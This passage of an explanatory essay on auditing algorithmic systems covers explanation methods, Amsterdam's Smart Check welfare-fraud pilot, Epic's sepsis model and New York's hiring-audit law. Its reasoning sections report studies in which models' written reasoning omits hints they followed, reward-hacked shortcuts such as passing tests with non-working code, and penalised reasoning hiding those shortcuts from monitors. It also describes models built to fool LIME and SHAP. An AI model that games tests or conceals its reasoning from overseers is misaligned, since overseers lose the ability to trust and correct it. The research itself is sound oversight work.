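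Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. Participants saw at least some disagreement in 96% of cases. In 86% of responses about how they resolved disagreements, they either gave an arbitrary rule, such as favouring one method, or admitted to having none. A team could therefore choose the more convenient explanation without intending to deceive anyone. The welfare office can prevent this by naming the method and its settings in the model card before anyone sees the results.

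*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users the confusion of conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### What an attribution can't establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more basic limit on SHAP and similar methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Suppose a model uses only the rent, an applicant pays €900, and the resulting score of 0.4 equals the average score. SHAP must give the rent an attribution of 0, because attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average. At rents slightly above €900, the score might rise steeply, fall steeply or stay the same. The attribution is 0 in all three cases, so it can't show what a small change in rent would do to the score.

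The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers every method whose attributions add up to the difference from a baseline and which treats features separately when they don't interact. For sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, such a method can't be guaranteed to do better than guessing at how the output responds to a change in one feature (specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity). If a user's test is guaranteed to detect a rising score at least 80% of the time, then for some models with a falling score it will wrongly report a rise at least 80% of the time.

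This is a worst case, and real models might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on standard datasets, ten per dataset, and checked the attributions against the networks' actual responses. SHAP was still close to guessing. LIME and two other local methods could do better on simple tables, but on images every method they tried was close to guessing.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, in which attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated. It proposes attributing the score to groups of features instead. In the welfare model, for example, rent and income could form one group.

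Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. To find out how rent affects one applicant's score, the office can score the same application at 20 different rents, changing nothing else. This gives a correct answer for those 20 versions without a theory of attribution. The office must still choose realistic versions, and changing one feature at a time can miss combinations like the one in the table at the start.

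### Models built to look innocent

All of this assumes that the developer hasn't tried to mislead the explanation method, which *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed is possible. LIME and SHAP query a model with altered cases, many of which look unlike real ones. A dishonest developer can add a component that recognises these artificial cases. The system then uses race to judge real people and a harmless feature to judge the artificial cases, so the explanation gives the harmless feature as the reason.

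*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack, but an auditor shouldn't rely on any single method. The office's test with 20 rents could fail in the same way if the altered applications look artificial. The records help because an auditor with the complete code may notice a component that has no legitimate purpose. Comparing outcomes for real people also avoids the problem, since the attack leaves the bias against them in place.

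### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even an accurate explanation protects applicants only if the caseworker acts on it. The best evidence on this comes from medicine. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations highlighted parts of the patient's chest X-ray.

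Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Compared with clinicians' accuracy without AI, the results were:

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model without explanations | −11.3 |
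| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations therefore recovered about two of the 11 points lost, which could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The test also used written cases, whereas clinicians on a ward work under time pressure and can examine the patient. Still, the result gives hospitals no good reason to rely on explanations as protection against a biased model.

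Later evidence is mixed. The review of medical imaging cites a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. By contrast, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that members of the public who had misread a radiology report sometimes corrected their answer after seeing the explanation of a wrong AI prediction. The explanation may have prompted them to reconsider their own reasoning. A welfare office could test whether its caseworkers react this way by including known wrong flags in a training exercise and counting how many they catch with and without explanations.

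### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, people could use it as the model and wouldn't need the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

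Rudin also disputes the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the data are tables of meaningful features. For example, a short list of rules predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Everyone can see the rules, so a defendant can check them and point out a mistake in the number of prior offences, though the rules could still be unfair.

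One common reply is that complex models are often more accurate, a point Lundberg and Lee make about large modern datasets. Few people would expect a short list of rules to classify X-rays as accurately as a neural network. Another reply is that a simple-looking model may not help its users. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can take in a linear formula with hundreds of important features. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes, so a readable model needs testing with its users too.

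For the fraud model, Rudin's argument seems stronger than the replies. The model uses tabular data, its errors harm people, and Amsterdam chose an interpretable model for the same task. If the office trains both an interpretable model and a black box, and the black box finds only two more wrongful applications in every 500, it is hard to justify giving thousands of applicants reasons that may be wrong. The office doesn't have this choice for the letter summariser, because no interpretable model can summarise letters well.

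### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A caseworker who wonders why the summariser left out a deadline may read this text as an explanation, but it is faithful only if it mentions what led to the answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When the model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Some hints told the model that it had gained the answer through unauthorised access, which a supervisor would particularly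 want to know. Claude mentioned these hints 41% of the time and R1 19%.

The researchers also trained models on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most versions of the test they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Training on harder tasks, for which reasoning should be more useful, raised faithfulness at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

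Both models are now old, and quiz questions with planted hints are unlike most real work. The tests still show why the absence of a suspicious remark proves little. But if the reasoning includes a remark that an applicant "sounds dishonest", the office has good reason to investigate, even though it can't be sure the remark affected the summary.

### Google's penalised reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from Google's production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to that reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good grade without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

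Over the run, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone who monitored only the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts themselves also rose by 26%, the number not mentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 out of 1,000 to 459 out of 1,260.

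In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, open mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The evidence is still from a single small run, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. Such control would make it easier for a model to leave things out.

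A customer can't detect this kind of training by reading the reasoning, so it again needs the vendor's records. Before the welfare office relies on the summariser's reasoning, it should ask the vendor whether any reward or penalty during training depended on that text, including by accident, and ask for the answer in the model card.

The office can also run a version of the hint test. It could take 200 letters, add a caseworker's note to each that calls the applicant difficult, and compare the summaries with and without the note. If 60 summaries become less favourable and the reasoning mentions the note in only 15 of those cases, the reasoning omitted the likely cause in the other 45. The test would also show that the note affects the summaries, which the office could fix by removing such notes before giving the letters to the model.

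## Checking the records against the live system

The tests described so far use old, altered or invented cases. To find out whether the fraud model treats this month's applicants as documented in its card, the welfare office has to run it on live applications and count the results. Amsterdam did this in 2023 with its Smart Check model, after putting it through nearly every other safeguard.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

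In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each benefit application and passes doubtful ones to an investigator, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's first reading. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. The city estimated that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

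Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a readable contribution from each input. It used 15 inputs, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that can stand in for them. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

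Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in these data. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

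The city assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. All three approved the project, but the Participation Council, whose 15 members include benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The council's comments led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to end the whole experiment. It wrote that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

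Before any live use, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
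| Share of sound applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data deserved an investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, making one measure equal across them usually makes another less equal, as with COMPAS.

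The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men more often than women. The city also applied this measure to its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

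The team then reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, it gave people with a Western nationality more weight and people with a non-Western nationality less. Among sound cases it did the reverse. After retraining, the gap between nationalities almost disappeared on the old applications, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But its existing tendency to wrongly flag full-time parents got worse. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results by origin could hide unfair treatment of women with a migration background.

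### The live pilot

In the pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 applications over a few months in 2023, and a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found more wrong flags for applicants with children, a group the city had not examined.

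The pilot's manager and others on the team wanted about 12 more months of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low for live applications, which contained far fewer problem cases than the training data. The city could easily have raised it, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

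Accounts of the pilot disagree. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot showed only that the model did no better than caseworkers had done earlier, possibly with different applicants.

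The table shows what each safeguard contributed.

| Safeguard | What it caught or changed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model without demographic inputs | People could see how each input affected a score | Errors still differed by nationality and sex |
| Development records | Outsiders could audit the model | The city could not recreate its own split between training and test data |
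| Impact assessments and expert approval | The city identified risks and planned measures against them | The bias in both the early test and the pilot |
| Participation Council | Fewer inputs, no use of age, an objection to the whole purpose | It had no power to stop the project |
| Test on old applications | Bias against non-Dutch people and men; the caseworkers' own bias | The bias that appeared in live use |
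| Pilot | More flags, no clear gain in accuracy, a new bias | It could not spare the people wrongly flagged during it |

### A register entry that outlived its evidence

Smart Check still has an entry, *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The entry was last changed on 10 September 2025, almost two years after the city stopped the pilot. It still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it assesses applications better than staff. Both claims were consistent with the tests on old applications, but the pilot contradicted them. The entry marks the model as "Out of use", with an end date of September 2023, but it gives no pilot results and still lists a decision as due after the pilot.

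Some accounts also omit the Participation Council's objection. The summary of Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input" but does not mention that it wanted the city to stop.

A register can also leave out a system that is in use. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the Dutch benefits agency has used an unregistered algorithm since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. The agency wants to offer them help, but in May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that staff looking for misuse could also read the notes from the help sessions. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports incomplete register entries and calls purchased algorithms a blind spot. An inspector should therefore ask an office for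 its software contracts as well as its register entries.

### Did the safeguards fail?

De Zwart argues that Amsterdam used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still pursued "fundamentally a bad idea". The Participation Council had rejected the idea more than a year before the pilot, for reasons that better test results would not have addressed. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, says that what counts as justified profiling is a political question and that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. According to van Trigt in *Amnesty International* (2026), the organization wants a ban on government risk profiling and wants authorities to stop using it in the meantime.

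Others think the process worked, because the city tested its model, found that it did not perform as hoped, and stopped within months. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that ending the project meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than those caseworkers.

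The second view is more convincing about the pilot, but the first is more convincing about the approvals before it. Over half the cases in the training data were problems, while caseworkers flagged 7% of their actual caseload, and reviewers could have questioned that mismatch. They could hardly have predicted that the bias would reverse. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. That is a reason to run pilots, but also to ask first whether the purpose justifies testing on people who need the money.

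### The Epic sepsis model

Amsterdam tested a model it had built itself, but an organisation that buys a model often starts with the developer's figures, which may not hold for its own cases. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical records software, released a model to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model from three sites (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies totaling 922,754 cases and found 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. With that much variation, a hospital could not use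 even the outside average to predict how the model would perform on its own patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the weak results. One is that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model may have got credit for repeating that suspicion.

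Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version learns from each hospital's own past patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own range was 0.83 to 0.86, so outside results now broadly support its figures. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four systems. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

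Even the new version raises many false alarms. In an evaluation at the University of Michigan, 4.1% of patients had sepsis. The researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases, and it also flagged about 17% of patients without sepsis. Among 10,000 patients, it would catch 246 of the 410 with sepsis and raise about 1,630 false alarms, so only 13% of the patients it flagged would have sepsis. At the other three systems, the share was 20% to 26%.

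The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more cases. The results also depend on whether one counts cases or individual scores. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and Wong and colleagues found that sepsis followed within four hours of only 2% to 4% of the high scores. A hospital that wants to know how often the alarm will interrupt its nurses needs both kinds of figure.

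### Running a pilot

The welfare office can avoid several of these problems by planning its pilot as follows:

1. Choose the measures, the groups and the stopping rule before seeing any results. For example, the office could agree to stop if the model wrongly flags sound applications from one group at a rate at least five percentage points above another's and chance is an unlikely explanation, or if its flags are right no more often than the caseworkers'. Someone outside the team should have the authority to enforce the rule.
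2. Run the model silently at first. It scores every new application, but nobody acts on the scores.
3. Compare it with current practice on the same applications. Caseworkers make their choices without seeing the scores. Investigators then open the files that either the model or the caseworkers picked, without knowing who picked them.
4. Investigate a random sample of the files that neither picked. Otherwise the office can't estimate how many wrongful applications both missed, or how many sound ones there were in total.
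5. If the silent run goes well, let the scores affect a limited number of applicants for a fixed period, with an advance payment for anyone whose benefit is delayed.
6. Publish the results, including bad ones, and add them to the model card.

Wong and colleagues used a similar comparison. Once a hospital had switched to the new sepsis model, the old one kept scoring the same patients without raising alerts, so differences between patients could not explain why the new model did better.

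### How many cases are enough

Suppose a pilot finds that the model wrongly flags 20% of sound applications from men and 26% of those from women. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the office compares the gap with its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary from sample to sample. With *n* sound applications from each group, the standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80/*n* + 0.26 × 0.74/*n*).

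| Sound applications per group | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.2 percentage points | 6 / 4.2 = 1.4 |
| 800 | 2.1 percentage points | 6 / 2.1 = 2.9 |

A common rule is to take a gap seriously when it exceeds about two standard errors. If the model treated both groups equally, a gap of at least 1.4 standard errors would occur by chance about 15% of the time, while a gap of at least 2.9 would occur less than 1% of the time. The office therefore can't tell the two rates apart with 200 people per group (1.4 standard errors), but it can with 800 (2.9).

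A small pilot that finds no clear bias proves very little. If the true rates in two groups were 20% and 26%, a pilot with 200 people per group would miss the difference about 70% of the time, and one with 800 per group would miss it about 20% of the time.

Small groups take longest to test. If 5% of sound applicants are self-employed, the office needs about 16,000 sound applications to get 800 from self-employed people. At 10,000 applications a year, that takes more than a year and a half. The office could collect most of the 800 during the silent run, or keep self-employed people out of the model until it has enough.

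Relative differences such as Amsterdam's 22% are hard to judge without the underlying rates. In a hypothetical pilot with 800 men and 800 women, that difference would be 2.1 standard errors if the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, but only 1.4 if it wrongly flagged 10%.

Testing many groups also creates false alarms. If the office makes eight independent comparisons and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 34%. The office should decide in advance which comparisons matter most and check any surprising result on new applications.

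### Monitoring after launch

After launch, live applications may come to differ from those in the pilot. The office can check the inputs and the number of flags every week. If the model normally flags 1,350 of 10,000 applications a year, an average week has about 192 applications and 26 flags, and most weeks have between 16 and 36 flags. A week with 40 flags would justify an investigation. The cause might be a faulty data feed or a change in the benefit rules that brought in different applicants.

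A steady number of flags doesn't prove that the model still works, because it could be flagging the wrong people at the same rate. The office also has to count how many flags turn out to be right, which it can do only after the investigations. It should keep investigating a random sample of unflagged applications too. If it stops, it will learn only about the applications the model flags, and a new version trained on those findings would have no data on the rest.

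The office also needs an incident log for harm and near misses, such as when a payment is stopped by mistake or a caseworker uses the score to refuse a benefit. Each entry should give the date, the model's hash, what happened to the applicant, who noticed, and what the office did about it. Staff should be able to add an entry without asking the team that built the model. Complaints from applicants belong in the log, but a low number is weak evidence that the model does little harm if applicants don't know that it flagged them.

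Whenever the office changes the model, the threshold or the permitted uses, it should update the model card and the public register at the same time. The pilot's results stay in the record even after the office withdraws the model. A named person should be responsible for these records, because the original team may have moved on and documents go out of date when nobody is assigned to maintain them.

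### New York's hiring audits

An office that monitors its own model has a reason to overlook bad results, so some laws require an outside audit. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for bias by sex and race. The employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tools.

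The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply with that law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

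Missing data can make the ratio almost meaningless. Suppose another 30 people applied without stating their sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 / 130 = 0.31 and their impact ratio 0.62. If the tool advanced them, the rate would be 70 / 130 = 0.54 and the ratio 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues used this method on published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This method makes the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belongs to one group. When they instead assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

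They examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83% of them, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and 53% reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Some auditors used test data in place of real applications, and at least one generated the applicants' scores at random, so its results could reveal nothing about the tool. Without version numbers, readers often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed between annual audits. Some employers also replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

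Most employers seem to have published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Including later corrections from employers, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. It could not conclude that the rest had broken the law, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. They may have had no such tool, or may have had an audit and kept it private. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

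The published audits in that study looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios (2%) below 0.8. This contradicts Gerchick and colleagues' 53% less than it seems to, because they counted every audit with at least one low ratio, and they had many more audits. Selective publication may also have played a part. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime. *Null Compliance* cites auditors from these interviews whose clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

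The city did little to check. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller on the city's enforcement up to June 2025. City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits, though nobody has confirmed them and one company can account for several. The Comptroller also found that 75% of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department responsible.

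The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so this review missed employers that had published nothing. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. The city cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had hardly looked for any. (Timko and Schmidt's firm sells audits under this law, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

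### What an auditor needs to see

An audit's value depends heavily on what the auditor can examine. Under Local Law 144, the employer hires the auditor but usually rents the tool from a vendor. *Null Compliance* notes that typically neither the employer nor the auditor can see the vendor's training data or how the tool works.

Amsterdam gave outsiders more access by disclosing several versions of Smart Check, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. For Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, journalists therefore sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. This protected applicants' privacy but took a lot of time, and the journalists had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of manipulation, but when the city repeated some of its earlier work, it could not reproduce all of its results exactly.

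Before an audit begins, the welfare office should sign a contract that lets the auditor choose which applications to examine, copy the model file from the live server and see individual records under a duty of confidentiality. The office may remove personal data and security details from the report, but it can't block or delay publication over bad results. The report should include the model's hash and the dates of the applications, and the office should keep every past report online.
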